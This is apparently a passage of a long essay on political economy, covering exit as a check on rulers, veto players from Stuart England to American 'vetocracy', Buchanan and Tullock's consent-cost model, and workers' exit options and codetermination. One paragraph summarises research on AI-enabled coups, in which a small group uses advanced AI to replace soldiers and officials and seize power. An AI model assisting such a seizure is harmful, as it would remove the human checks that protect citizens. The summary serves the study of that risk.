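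Imagine a town of 1,000 households that each pay $5,000 a year in local tax. Fifty of them would move if the tax rose at all. An increase of $100 would bring in $95,000 from the 950 households that stayed, but lose the $250,000 the other fifty paid. Unless the town saves more than $155,000 by no longer serving those fifty, the council will not make the increase.

This protection has limits. An increase of $300 would bring in $285,000, more than the town would lose. The council could also give the fifty mobile households a rebate and then raise everyone else's tax without losing anybody. A few people who might leave protect the rest only when the leader has to treat everyone alike and the possible loss is large enough. A company that fixes a dangerous machine to keep its best engineer also makes it safer for everyone else who uses it, but giving her a secret pay rise instead would do nothing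 for her colleagues.

Clark and colleagues describe how Mexico's governments between 1876 and 1929 preyed on the general population but looked after industries that used sophisticated technology, where people had skills they could take elsewhere. They also suggest that the United States government rescued banks more quickly than carmakers in 2008 partly because banks had better exit options. That example is weaker, since the government's response seems to be explained at least as well by the danger that failing banks would bring down other businesses.

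Buchanan relied on voting as well as exit. He thought people who could not or would not move would still have more influence in a small community than in a large one, because one vote among a hundred is more likely to be decisive than one among a million.

### Leaders who do not need the people who leave

Nigeria's railway managers could tolerate losing customers because the government kept paying. Other leaders can tolerate departures because they can easily find replacements. Schoppa makes this point about proposals to let patients choose between publicly funded health care providers. No provider depends much on one patient, especially if another soon takes that patient's place.

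When a leader can do without people, their threat to leave is weaker and they also gain less by organising. In Russia in the 1990s, workers often accepted long delays in their wages instead of striking. Gehlbach links this partly to the concentration of unpaid wages among employers who dominated their local labour markets and had little to fear if workers left. Such an employer has a high q<sub>L</sub>, which is what the leader is left with after a departure. If q<sub>L</sub> is 0.6 instead of 0.2, and a departure still leaves the citizens with 0.2, organising raises the citizens' share only from 0.2 to 0.3. They will not organise if doing so takes effort worth 0.25 to them.

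Oil can have a similar effect on a government. A ruler who can fund the state by selling oil has less need for taxpayers and the investments they might move abroad, so L falls. Clark and colleagues infer that what matters is the share of government revenue from natural resources, not the total amount. A country may earn a lot from oil and still depend mostly on its taxpayers.

Foreign aid also makes a government less dependent on its own people but more dependent on donors. Donors can then demand reforms, but only if they can credibly threaten to stop paying, which they can't do if they need the government as an ally. Clark and colleagues cite research that found a link between aid and democratic reform after the Cold War but not during it, when donors cared more about alliances.

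Automation could reduce a ruler's need for soldiers and officials. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, point out that even dictators now rely on other people to staff their armies and governments. They warn that a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize power once AI surpasses the best human experts in areas such as weapons development and strategic planning. If a ruler could replace soldiers and officials with such systems, their threat to resign would no longer restrain the ruler, however easily they could find other work.

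People who have leverage now may therefore want protection that will outlast it. An investor has little reason to trust a ruler's promise of low taxes if the ruler may soon find another source of money. Clark and colleagues argue that limits on the ruler's future power make the promise believable, so a ruler who needs investment has a reason to accept representative institutions. They think such institutions also help explain why oil and other resources did not undermine democracy in Canada, Norway, the United Kingdom and the United States, which all had well-established democratic institutions before the resource money arrived.

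## What do veto points prevent, and what do they cost?

An investor who fears a future tax may want a parliament that can block it, but the same parliament can block a tax that would fund reopening a hospital. Which changes a veto will stop depends on what each veto player wants and what the current policy is.

### Three vetoes over ten hospitals

Tsebelis treats policies as points in a space and assumes that each veto player prefers points closer to its own ideal. The simplest space is a line. Suppose a country has ten public hospitals, and a line from 0 to 10 shows how many are shut. The assembly would ideally have 2 shut, the senate 5 and the president 9, and all three must agree to any change.

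If four hospitals are shut, nothing can change, because the assembly would veto any more closures and the senate and the president would veto any reopening. If none is shut, all three want some closures. The assembly's ideal is two, so it likes four closures no better than none, and it likes more than four even less. Only one, two or three closures would therefore be better than the status quo for all three. Tsebelis calls the set of policies that can beat the status quo its winset.

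| Hospitals shut now | What all three would accept | What the president would do alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | More than 0 and fewer than 4 | Shut nine |
| 4 | No change | Shut five more, making nine |
| 9 | No change | Keep nine shut |
| 10 | More than 8 and fewer than 10 | Reopen one, leaving nine shut |

A president who ruled alone would end up with nine closures from any starting point, and could later use a veto to keep them.

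The senate's position lies between those of the other two players, so its veto makes no difference, as in Jahn's example of social spending. The gap between the outermost players matters more. With seven hospitals shut, all three players would agree to reopen some if the president's ideal were five closures, but none would reopen if it were nine. The right to make proposals also matters. When every hospital is open, a president who can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer will propose three closures, whereas the assembly would propose two.

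Tsebelis uses similar reasoning to explain why President Bill Clinton's ambitious health care plan failed in the 1990s, although smaller changes later passed. His example of removing vetoes comes from Europe, where the member governments had informally agreed to make decisions in the Council of Ministers unanimously. In 1987 the Single European Act introduced voting by qualified majority, which requires more than half the votes but less than all of them. Hundreds of measures followed, and the governments completed the single market within five years. The voting rule was probably not the only cause, since governments that gave up their vetoes presumably wanted a single market already.

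Tsebelis does not consider stability good or bad in itself. A patient who welcomes a veto that stops hospitals from closing will resent the same veto power when it stops closed hospitals from reopening. Tsebelis also warns that if politicians cannot change policy, judges and officials may make the decisions instead. In *Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis 1995), he links vetoes to the fall of governments in parliamentary systems and expects deadlock to threaten the regime itself in presidential ones.

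### Why would a ruler accept a veto?

In Federalist No. 51, a 1788 essay defending the proposed American constitution, James Madison argued that a government must be able to control the people it governs and must also control itself. He saw elections as the main control on government but wanted "auxiliary precautions" as well. Each branch would have the power to resist the others, and ambitious politicians would use that power to protect their own positions. Alexander Hamilton, who wrote many of the other Federalist essays, admitted that a president who can veto bad laws can also veto good ones, but he thought it worth losing a few good laws to stop the bad ones.

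Madison and Hamilton explain why citizens might want vetoes. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, show why a ruler might also gain from them. A king who borrows money promises to repay it, but he may later do better by keeping it. His reputation gives him some reason to repay, since he may want another loan. But a king who could soon lose his throne in a war has little reason to care about future credit. Reputation can also fail to restrain a king when a new lender appears. Edward I of England confiscated the wealth of the Jews in the late thirteenth century, once Italian merchants had begun operating on a larger scale.

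Lenders who foresee this will demand more interest or refuse to lend. As Clark and colleagues argued about investors, a limit on the ruler's power can make the promise believable. Here, the king cannot change the terms of a loan without the consent of the lenders' representatives.

The Stuart kings of seventeenth-century England changed the terms without such consent. In 1617 James I borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10 per cent. At the end of the year, he paid the interest but not the principal, and demanded that the lenders renew the loan. They received no interest for the next several years and did not get their money back until 1628. In 1672 Charles II partly repudiated a debt of more than £1 million.

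In the Glorious Revolution of 1688, William and Mary replaced James II. After that, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of its loans and could no longer dismiss judges who displeased it. Parliament set aside particular taxes to pay the interest on new long-term loans. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to £16.7 million in 1697, roughly 40 per cent of national output. The interest rate on long-term loans fell from 14 per cent in 1693 to 3 per cent in 1731. North and Weingast infer that lenders now saw much less risk, since such a sharp rise in borrowing would otherwise have pushed rates up. William benefited too, because he could pay for a major war against France.

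North and Weingast argue that Parliament could not easily cheat lenders as the Stuarts had because, like the Crown, it could not easily act alone. Only the Crown could propose spending, only the Commons could grant the money, and the Lords had to assent. Independent courts set further limits. Parliament also represented wealthy people, who had good reason to keep the government's promises to lenders. Most English people had neither a vote nor a veto, so these promises protected them much less.

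### Did Parliament's veto make the difference?

Interest rates support this account less well than they first seem to. Sussman and Yafeh (2002), in *Constitutions and commitment*, found that British rates stayed fairly high for much of the eighteenth century and moved with Dutch rates. Some of the fall may therefore have had causes outside England. Sussman and Yafeh also found that the extra interest lenders charged for the risk of British government debt remained high after 1688 and even rose in the following decades.

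Kings who faced fewer checks could borrow cheaply too. In the early 1690s the English Crown paid 10 per cent on short-term loans, while France offered 5 per cent on long-term ones. Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, takes these figures from the historian Stephan Epstein but disputes his view that England's problem was mainly technical. Continental monarchs had broken their parliaments, so they could raise taxes to repay their debts, while English kings needed the consent of a Parliament that distrusted them. On this account, divided power made England a bad borrower until Crown and Parliament found a way to cooperate.

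Cox still regards the Revolution as a turning point, but he emphasises different vetoes. Parliament began to grant important taxes for short periods, at first only six months for customs duties. Cox estimates that the present value of the revenue Parliament could threaten to withhold rose from 7 per cent of James II's annual income to 69 per cent of William and Mary's. From 1693 Parliament could also block new public debt. England had no long-term funded debt before that year, but had £29.6 million by 1715. By 1700 tax receipts were three times their average before the Revolution.

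Cox thinks the amount lent is a better test than the interest rate. Charging an untrustworthy king more gives him a stronger reason to default, so lenders may prefer to lend him less, or for a shorter time. He also doubts that a veto could have prevented every default. A veto could block a decision to cancel the debt, but if the taxes set aside for a loan brought in too little, repayment required a new tax, and either the king or Parliament could cause a default by refusing to approve one.

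Who holds a veto may matter more than how many vetoes there are. Stasavage (2002) points out in *Credible Commitment in Early Modern Europe* that most members of Parliament were landowners, who could have lowered their own taxes by defaulting. He argues that lenders were safest when the Whig party was strong, because it united them with landowners who shared their views on religion and foreign policy. In 1710 a Tory ministry took office and the Tories won the Commons in a landslide. Bank of England shares fell by 20 per cent between July and early November. The government then had to pay more for long-term loans, although Parliament had the same vetoes as before.

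In France, one 1715 proposal to limit the monarchy was even meant to make it easier to repudiate the debt. Stasavage concludes that having several veto points improves credibility on average but is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. *Questioning Credible Commitment*, a collection by historians and economists, also argues that public creditors needed more than one kind of assurance. By the same reasoning, a senate veto gives the dialysis patient little protection if most senators want her hospital shut.

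### When too many people can refuse

The Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth had an extreme form of veto. Under the liberum veto, any deputy in its parliament, the Sejm, could end the session and cancel everything it had passed. According to the historical essay *Liberum veto*, this had some benefits at first, because one deputy could make the majority reconsider and consider the provinces' interests. But reaching agreement was already slow. University of Oxford's *When is a Parliament not a Parliament?* quotes John Peyton, an English observer in 1598, who thought the unanimity principle made it hard to pass measures for the public good, especially if they cost money.

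In 1669 a deputy used the veto to dissolve the Sejm for the first time, and rival political groups later used it against each other. During the reign of Augustus III, from 1733 to 1763, only one Sejm avoided dissolution. Between 1772 and 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria divided Poland-Lithuania among themselves. The veto was one cause among several, because a parliament that cannot finish a session will struggle to pay for an army.

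The political scientist Francis Fukuyama uses "vetocracy" for a less extreme version of this problem in the United States. In *The Decay of American Political Institutions* (The American Interest, 2013), he argued that the American system lets too many actors block policy changes. The constitution's checks were meant to restrain the executive, but polarised parties, interest groups and the courts have made them much more obstructive. A group that loses in Congress can continue the fight in court, as happened with the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law. Private lawsuits to enforce federal law rose from fewer than 100 a year in the late 1960s to more than 22,000 by the late 1990s.

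Fukuyama takes one example from the legal scholar Robert Kagan. In the 1970s the Port of Oakland, in California, began planning to dredge its harbour for larger container ships. At least four federal agencies, responsible for engineering, wildlife, fisheries and the environment, and their state counterparts had to approve the plan. Opponents went to court over successive plans for disposing of the toxic material, and each new plan brought longer delays and higher costs. The final plan came in 1994, at least fourteen years after the process began, and cost many times the original estimates.

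A project can fail this way even if every requirement seems reasonable. If it needs eight independent approvals and has a 90 per cent chance of getting each one, it has only about a 43 per cent chance of getting all eight.

Two books published in 2025 make related complaints about building in the United States. In *Abundance*, Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson argue that rules and reviews, often with good aims, have made it too hard to build housing, transport and clean energy. They direct much of their criticism at places that liberals govern. In *Why Nothing Works*, Marc Dunkelman describes how progressives who once wanted powerful public agencies came to distrust them, partly because of planners such as Robert Moses, who built highways through New York neighbourhoods whose residents could do little to stop him. Removing every veto over construction could again leave residents with little power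 to stop such projects.

Fukuyama recognises that easier access to the courts gave power to groups that had been excluded from politics, beginning with African Americans. The campaigners who won the 1954 Supreme Court case against school segregation could not have relied on southern state governments, because segregationists controlled them. But vetoes had also helped protect segregation, since southern senators used the filibuster, prolonging debate to prevent votes on civil rights bills. Checks and balances turned back some of President Donald Trump's worst instincts, according to a later article in The American Interest, which still describes vetocracy as a long-term problem.

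Critics also disagree about how much obstruction veto players cause. The political scientists Anthony McGann and Michael Latner argued in 2013 that democracies with many parties are more flexible than veto player theory predicts. A party in a coalition may be unable to block a change if the others can find a new partner. Tsebelis argues that people who admire the American constitution should not blame Congress and the president for gridlock, because the constitution itself promotes stability.

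### Fewer vetoes, with elections

Vitalik Buterin, who described entrepreneurs as dictators in a box, proposed a more selective approach in a 2021 essay. He imagined an axis from "bulldozer", where one actor can do something important and disruptive without asking permission, to "vetocracy", where such an action needs the approval of many actors, any of whom can stop it. He thought there was too much vetocracy in the physical world and too much bulldozing in the digital one.

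He advised protecting basic institutions with strong vetoes so that people can safely act quickly and independently within them. Ethereum's base network should be hard to change, while people who build applications on it should have more freedom. For a state, this suggests making it hard to change the election law and easy to repair a hospital roof. Some decisions are harder to classify. Closing a hospital for a month may be routine, but selling its building could be almost impossible to reverse.

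A country can remove vetoes and still keep elections. Tsebelis counts only one veto player in a Westminster system, the British model in which a single party usually controls both parliament and government. The governing party can pass most laws it wants, but voters can remove it at the next election. Fukuyama suggests in The American Interest that such a government may even be more accountable. Voters in a European parliamentary system can change an unpopular regulation by changing the government, whereas American judges who shape policy are unelected and usually serve for life.

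Poland-Lithuania had many vetoes even though most of its people, including the peasants, had no vote in parliament. Gridlock is therefore a reason to remove some vetoes, but not in itself a reason to prefer an unelected ruler. However, a government that nobody can block might postpone or rig the next election, which is one reason many democracies let independent courts enforce election law.

### How many people should have to agree?

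In their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*, James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock imagined people choosing rules before they know which side they will be on in later decisions. *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of the book, compares rules by the number of people who must consent, called k here. A higher k protects each person from more of the decisions that would harm her, and if k includes everyone, she can stop all of them. But a higher k also makes agreement slower and more expensive, so the best k minimizes the combined cost of harmful decisions and of reaching agreement.

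The cost of deciding rises sharply as a voting rule approaches unanimity, because each person can demand a high price for consent. *The Costs of Decision-Making*, a later chapter, illustrates this with towns where 20 per cent of nearby property owners can block a change in land use. If every owner had to consent, a stubborn one could hold out for most of the gain, but under the 20 per cent rule he cannot demand a fortune because he may not find enough neighbours to join his protest. Buchanan and Tullock accept that dictatorship would be best if the cost of deciding were the only cost. But they argue that nobody who thought the dictator might harm her would rationally hand over important decisions.

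Suppose, for illustration, that a group has 100 members. Each expects to lose 100 − k from decisions that others impose on her and k²/100 from the time and effort of reaching agreement.

| Members who must consent (k) | Harm from others' decisions | Cost of deciding | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 0.01 | 99.01 |
| 25 | 75 | 6.25 | 81.25 |
| 50 | 50 | 25 | 75 |
| 75 | 25 | 56.25 | 81.25 |
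| 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The total cost is lowest, at 75, when k, the number of consents required, is 50. Requiring one more consent reduces the harm by 1 but raises the cost of deciding by about k/50, so it is worthwhile only while k is below 50. One-person rule and unanimity are almost equally bad, the first because of the harm it allows and the second because of the cost of deciding.

The best k depends on how much harm the group's decisions could do, so it need not be half the members. If they could do twice as much harm, 200 − 2k, the best rule would be unanimity. If they could do half as much, the best k would be 25. Buchanan and Tullock likewise thought people would want something close to unanimity for decisions that might take away their property, but less demanding rules for most public services.

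The example simplifies one-person rule because, in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, k = 1 means that any member can act for the whole group, as if every resident of a town could order road repairs at public expense. A single road commissioner would order fewer repairs, so 99 may be too high an estimate of the harm from rule by one particular person. But that person could harm the same people every time, whereas Buchanan and Tullock's members expect to win some decisions and lose others.

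### What changes when members can leave?

Buchanan and Tullock point out in *The Costs of Decision-Making* that the most people should expect to lose from a group's decisions is the cost of moving to another group. Suppose any member can leave at cost x after learning what the group has decided. Her harm is now the smaller of 100 − k and x. She has already borne the cost of deciding, so leaving does not reduce it.

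If x is 20, each member loses about 20 under one-person rule. Requiring fifty consents raises the loss to 45, because members also spend 25 on reaching agreement. If x is 90, each member loses about 90 under one-person rule and 75 when fifty consents are required. One-person rule is therefore better only when x is below about 75.

This calculation quantifies the exit argument. If employees can leave for much less than 75 and citizens cannot, it favours a chief executive who decides alone and a state that needs wider consent. But it assumes that the ruler cannot change x, and a president can raise x after taking power by closing the border or confiscating emigrants' savings.

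Members of the same group may also lose very different amounts by leaving. Suppose 80 of the 100 members would each lose 20, and the other 20 members would each lose 95.

| | One-person rule | Fifty must consent |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to each of the 80 mobile members | About 20 | 45 |
| Cost to each of the 20 others | About 95 | 75 |
| Average cost | About 35 | 51 |

One-person rule has a lower average cost than requiring fifty consents, 35 compared with 51, but it leaves the twenty worse off. Buchanan and Tullock thought that people who can leave easily would also spend less on bargaining. If x limited each member's cost of deciding as well as her harm, the average with fifty consents would fall to 47, still above the average under one-person rule. Requiring only ten consents keeps the average at 35 and lowers the twenty's cost from 95 to 91.

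Someone might accept one-person rule for its lower average if she did not know which group she would belong to, but she would have good reason to refuse if she already knew she was one of the twenty. Buchanan and Tullock acknowledge that their analysis has little relevance to a society with sharp, lasting divisions, where one group already has a clear advantage when people choose the rules.

In principle, the eighty could compensate the twenty. Compared with requiring fifty consents, one-person rule saves the eighty about 25 each, or 2,000 in total, and costs the twenty about 20 each, or 400. If each of the eighty paid slightly more than 5 into a fund for the twenty, everyone would be better off under one-person rule. But the ruler could cancel the payments once in power. The twenty could neither block this nor easily leave, so they would have little more security than the Londoners who lent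 money to James I.

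## How free are employees to leave, and does a say at work add anything?

According to the exit argument, a chief executive may rule without vetoes because employees lose little by resigning. How much the engineer in the bed factory would lose depends on who else is hiring, what they pay, and whether her contract lets her work for them.

### Does the right to quit make employees free?

In *Private Government* (2017), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that most Americans work under a dictatorship, with the chief executive as dictator. In her description, the rulers own all the means of production and plan everything from the centre. Nobody elects them, and they can change their orders without notice, read their subjects' e-mail and punish them for what they do in their free time. The usual penalty for serious disobedience is exile, which in a company means dismissal.

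She calls a government private when it can give people orders, backed by sanctions, and treats its decisions as none of their business. American employers have this power because the default contract is employment at will, which lets them dismiss someone for any reason the law doesn't forbid. Their authority can therefore extend to how employees live at home. In the early twentieth century, the Ford Motor Company sent inspectors to employees' houses without warning, and paid its $5 daily wage only to those who kept clean homes and did not drink.

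Anderson accepts that decency and market pressure keep most employers from using all their power. She objects to employees having to depend on this restraint. Philosophers in the republican tradition call this domination, which means being subject to another's unchecked power to interfere, whether or not that power is used.

Anderson doubts that the right to quit removes employers' power over their employees. In the United States, people who resign usually lose their claim to unemployment insurance, so an employee may hurt herself more by quitting than her boss could by firing her. Anderson compares employment with marriage under coverture, the old legal doctrine by which a wife lost her right to own property and make contracts. If the law had kept coverture as the default but let either spouse divorce at will and let couples negotiate different terms, a few women would have won good terms,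 but most would still have lived under their husbands' authority. Anderson concludes that "consent to an option within a set cannot justify the option set itself."

This is also a reply to Mayer's point that employees could have refused the job. But Anderson mainly describes American employment, and her account fits less well where employers need a good reason to dismiss people. She also agrees that leaving a job is generally easier than leaving a country.

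### Are there millions of alternatives?

The economist Arnold Kling rejected an earlier version of Anderson's argument on the website Econlib (2012). He wrote that people who dislike how Walmart treats its staff should work for Costco instead. Kling admitted that employees find it harder to leave than customers do, but thought leaving was still a workable option. A reader, Nicholas Weininger, added that the world has a couple of hundred countries but millions of employers. He said that anyone who dislikes all those employers can start a business, which is hard but trivial compared with starting a country.

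Weininger is right about the difference in scale, but few of those millions of employers want to hire a 58-year-old machinist and are within driving distance of his house. Leaving also helps only if other employers differ in the respect that matters, as Costco does in Kling's example. González-Ricoy (2014), in *The Republican Case for Workplace Democracy*, imagines an archipelago with open borders where a dictator rules every island, so anyone who leaves one dictator ends up under another. Similarly, a woman gains little from changing jobs if every employer in her industry discriminates against women.

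Starting a business is a realistic choice for some people. In 2005, 16.8 per cent of workers in the mostly rich countries of the OECD were self-employed. But in *Little Republics*, González-Ricoy notes that self-employed people earn less on average than employees, work longer hours and are more likely to lose their work.

Only part of the economy could run this way, also because nobody can operate a steelworks or an airport alone. Anderson describes a compromise that some New England factories tried in the years between the Civil War and the First World War. Independent contractors worked inside the factory, each making one part and selling it to the contractor at the next stage. They held back information and new ideas to get a better price at the next negotiation, and they wore out the machines too quickly. Companies with ordinary managers replaced them. Anderson accepts that this explains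 why most people work under a boss, but says it doesn't explain why the boss should have any power over whom they vote for or sleep with.

González-Ricoy argues that costless exit is neither possible nor desirable. One of his reasons comes from a 1984 model by the economists Carl Shapiro and Joseph Stiglitz. If every dismissed worker could get an identical job the next morning, the threat of dismissal would not make anyone work harder. Employers who cannot watch everyone therefore pay more to make the job worth keeping. When they all do this, wages rise above the level at which everyone can find work, and the resulting unemployment makes workers more careful about quitting.

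Even without unemployment, people who leave would lose their colleagues and the value of skills that only one company needs. A generous basic income would replace some of the lost pay but not the self-respect many people get from work. Employees may also want to make it harder for themselves to leave. A bed manufacturer has little reason to spend a year training an engineer who may join a competitor on the day she finishes, so both sides could gain if she promises to stay.

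### How strongly does quitting respond to pay?

Economists use "monopsony" to mean an employer's power to cut pay without losing all its workers. They usually measure it by the elasticity of labour supply to the firm, the percentage by which a company's workforce changes when it alone changes its pay by 1 per cent. In a perfectly competitive market this elasticity is infinite, because everyone leaves after the smallest cut. In their review, *Monopsony Makes it Big* (2026), Caldwell, Dube and Naidu report that most estimates lie between 1 and 4, with a median of about 2.

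In the simplest model, a profit-maximising employer pays workers η/(1 + η) of what the last worker hired adds to revenue, where η is the elasticity.

| Elasticity (η) | Workforce lost after a 10 per cent pay cut | Pay as a share of what the last worker adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 10 per cent | 50 per cent |
| 2 | About 20 per cent | 67 per cent |
| 4 | About 40 per cent | 80 per cent |

The last column shows what employers could do, and actual wages may be higher. Caldwell and colleagues point out that a minimum wage may stop an employer from using its power, and that some employers pay more because workers then try harder. The employer still has the power and could use it if the minimum wage disappeared, which is close to what republicans mean by domination. An employer can have this power without being the only one in town, because workers may know about only a few of the jobs on offer,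 or prefer one for its short commute.

The Economic Policy Institute, a labour-oriented think tank in Washington, estimates from experiments and similar evidence that a 10 per cent pay cut raises the probability of quitting by 20 to 30 per cent. That increase is relative to the usual quit rate, so it can make quitting sound more common than it is. If 20 of a factory's 100 machinists would have left this year anyway, 24 to 26 would leave after the cut, and about three quarters would stay and accept less.

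Some of the best evidence comes from drivers who could work for both Uber and Lyft. The economists Sydnee Caldwell and Emily Oehlsen randomly varied Uber drivers' pay and observed how many hours they moved between the companies. The Economic Policy Institute takes the results to imply that a 10 per cent difference in pay would lead only 40 to 50 per cent of drivers to switch, even though switching requires little more than opening another app and is easier than changing jobs is for most employees.

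Estimates of how strongly workers respond to pay vary widely with the method. *Monopsony in Labor Markets* (Sokolova and Sorensen, 2020) collected 1,320 estimates from 53 studies and found that direct measurements gave lower elasticities than indirect calculations. It also found signs that researchers tend to discard negative estimates, which raises the average and makes employers look weaker than they are. Paying workers less than they add is not always a sign of economic waste, as Kline (2025) explains in *Labor Market Monopsony*, but an efficient employer can still have power over people.

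Employers have more of this power over some groups than others. In American survey data, the Economic Policy Institute found that quitting responds less to pay among women than men (elasticities of 0.09 and 0.16), and less among Black workers than white workers (0.07 and 0.12). It considers the survey figures too low overall but thinks the comparisons between groups are informative. It also argues that employers design benefits and working conditions to keep the people most likely to leave. Collective bargaining therefore matters most to those least likely to leave. This is a problem for Buchanan's hope that a few mobile people will protect everyone else.

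None of these numbers directly measures how hard it is to leave a job. A machinist who stays after a pay cut may be trapped or may like the job, but in both cases the employer has cut his pay without losing him.

### What would they lose, and do they know?

Studies of mass layoffs suggest how much a job can be worth to the person who has it. In 1993 the economists Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan published a study of Pennsylvania workers who had spent at least six years with their employers. Those who lost their jobs at struggling companies earned about 25 per cent less a year than they otherwise would have, and the loss lasted for years. In 2011 Steven Davis and Till von Wachter found that such losses depend heavily on the state of the economy. American men who lost an established job in a mass layoff lost lifetime earnings worth 1.4 years of their old pay if national unemployment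 was below 6 per cent, and 2.8 years if it was above 8 per cent.

These figures overstate what people lose by resigning, since most people who resign choose when to leave and many already have another offer. They better reflect what an employee risks by disobeying. An engineer who refuses an order and has no other suitable employer nearby may be risking two years' pay.

Many employees also misjudge what they could earn elsewhere. In *Worker Beliefs about Outside Options* (2024), Simon Jäger, Christopher Roth, Nina Roussille and Benjamin Schoefer asked German workers what they would earn if they had to change employers, and compared the answers with estimates based on actual pay. Workers assumed that other employers paid about what they already earned. Those whose pay would have changed by 10 per cent expected a change of only about 1 per cent, so workers at low-paying companies were too pessimistic.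 When told what similar workers earned, they corrected their beliefs and became more interested in looking for another job or asking for a raise.

A person can therefore be able to leave easily and still not do so, which gives her employer more power over her than her actual options would. Publishing pay would reduce that power without giving anyone a vote, but it wouldn't help a machinist who already knows what other companies pay and lives too far away to work for them.

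### Non-competes, insurance, visas and shares

A non-compete clause bars an employee from joining or starting a competing business for some time after leaving. The engineer could resign from the bed factory but not use her ten years of experience at another one. Anderson says employers can no longer hold workers in bondage but can still "imprison workers' human capital". In a 2014 survey by the legal and management scholars Evan Starr, J.J. Prescott and Norman Bishara, about 18 per cent of American workers had such a clause, and 38 per cent had agreed to one at some point. The clauses were about as common in states whose courts would not enforce them as in states whose courts would, perhaps because many employees did not know when they were unenforceable.

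The Economic Policy Institute explains why employers use non-compete clauses when competition for workers is limited. The only employer in town does not need one, and in a perfectly competitive market, workers would demand too much extra pay for the clause to be worthwhile. Between these extremes, an employer can often get the clause for less than the employee loses by signing it. The usual defence is that non-competes protect trade secrets and make it safe to invest in training. This supports letting a well-paid engineer trade some freedom for something valuable, but it is a poor reason to restrict sandwich makers and summer camp counsellors, to whom Anderson says the clauses have spread.

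In April 2024 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American competition law, issued a rule banning nearly all non-competes. A federal judge in Texas struck the rule down in August, before it took effect. The commission dropped its appeal in September 2025 and now challenges particular companies' clauses. In 2026, an American's freedom to join a competitor still depends mostly on state law. California, Minnesota, North Dakota and Oklahoma refuse to enforce nearly all non-competes against employees, while a 2025 Florida law lets employers impose them on some highly paid employees for up to four years.

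Other ties affect only certain workers. Many Americans get health insurance through their jobs. Federal law often lets them keep it for 18 months after leaving, but they may have to pay the whole premium, including their employer's share. Using data from 1987, the economist Brigitte Madrian estimated that employer health insurance reduced the share of covered workers who quit each year from 16 to 12 per cent. The effect is probably smaller now, because since 2014 insurers have had to accept people who are already ill. A worker whose wife is having cancer treatment may still hesitate to change insurers.

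Someone on a work visa may lose the right to stay in the country along with the job. A foreign engineer on an American H-1B visa generally has up to 60 days after her job ends to find another sponsor, change her status or leave. González-Ricoy gives a harsher example from the sociologist Randy Hodson. Filipina domestic workers in Hong Kong signed two-year contracts, and the government made them leave within two weeks if their employers fired them. If they quit, they could not sign another contract. Hodson considered these rules a major reason the women put up with constant abuse.

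Unvested shares discourage people from leaving in a more comfortable way. A technology company may promise an engineer 1,000 shares a year for four years. If she leaves after two years, when each share is worth $50, she gives up $100,000. If the price doubles, she gives up $200,000. This is not much of a hardship, since her exit cost has risen because her job has become more valuable, and a competitor may offer her shares to make up for the loss. Employees with large shareholdings can still seriously threaten to leave, as OpenAI's did in 2023. But an engineer with $200,000 at stake may hesitate to contradict an executive who can dismiss her before her shares vest.

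The premise that people can easily leave companies holds for some employees some of the time. González-Ricoy contrasts an experienced surgeon in Rotterdam, who may find a similar job across the street, with an unskilled worker in bankrupt Detroit.

### What do board seats for workers change?

Anderson lists four ways to protect people from those who govern them: exit, the rule of law, guaranteed rights and voice. Rights can prevent some of the worst treatment. The food company Nabisco once threatened to suspend women on its production line for using the toilet, and in 1998 American regulators required employers to let workers use it. But this right is the same in every workplace, and the authorities often fail to enforce it for the poorest workers. Anderson thinks voice can adapt rules to local conditions, and mentions German codetermination as one successful model.

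Under codetermination, employees elect some members of the supervisory board, which appoints and oversees a company's managers. The economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling predicted in 1979 that workers would use this power to turn the company's assets into benefits for themselves, so investors would stop supplying capital, and output and wages would fall.

A German reform made it possible to test this. Before the reform, stock corporations generally had to give employees a third of the supervisory board seats. Parliament abolished the requirement for small stock corporations founded after 10 August 1994 but kept it for older ones. In *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining compared companies founded shortly before and after that date. The two groups should have been similar apart from the board seats. To check that nothing else had changed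 in 1994, they made the same comparison for limited liability companies, which the reform did not affect.

The research found no effect of having worker representatives on wages, or on the share of a company's income that went to workers. Investment did not fall, and companies with worker representatives seem, if anything, to have built up more capital.

In 1991, Finland gave workers in companies with at least 150 employees the right to representatives on the board or on an advisory council. In *Voice at Work* (2021), Jarkko Harju, Simon Jäger and Benjamin Schoefer compared how companies above and below that size changed after the law. Representation slightly raised productivity, capital per worker and companies' chances of survival. It had little or no effect on wages, health or job security.

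Having worker representatives in Finland had no effect on voluntary departures either. On a common reading of Hirschman, people who can complain effectively leave less often, so the result suggests that either the representatives changed little that mattered to employees or quitting depended mostly on other things.

The two studies are strong evidence against Jensen and Meckling's prediction, at least for this amount of representation, but much weaker evidence about the effects of giving workers control. Employees with a third of the board seats can ask questions, get information and argue, but the shareholders' representatives can outvote them on everything. In the largest German companies, employees have half the seats, but the chair, who normally represents the shareholders, can break a tie. Board seats therefore gave the employees in these studies more voice but no veto. German and Finnish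 workers also had unions and collective agreements whether or not they had board seats, so the effect might be different in a country where workers have neither.

Averages may also hide rare but important decisions. A representative who persuades a board to delay one factory closure in twenty years may be very valuable to the people who work there, without visibly changing average wages.

González-Ricoy uses such results as evidence that codetermination has no economic cost. *Firm Authority and Workplace Democracy* (González-Ricoy 2019), a reply to two other philosophers, also uses German studies that found little effect on pay to argue that codetermination may be too weak to protect workers' interests. Both claims may be true, but if board seats cost nothing because they change little, we can't infer from them what it would cost to let workers elect the chief executive.

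Even full control does not guarantee that managers will listen. Worker-members own the Mondragón cooperatives in the Basque Country and have equal votes. In 1992 LAB, a Basque trade union, complained that because the cooperatives had no unions, their directors were changing schedules and speeding up work in ways that employees of private companies would have resisted. LAB had an interest in saying so, but González-Ricoy takes the point seriously. In a large organisation, people need help understanding an investment plan to vote well on it.

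### Would good laws and a real way out be enough?

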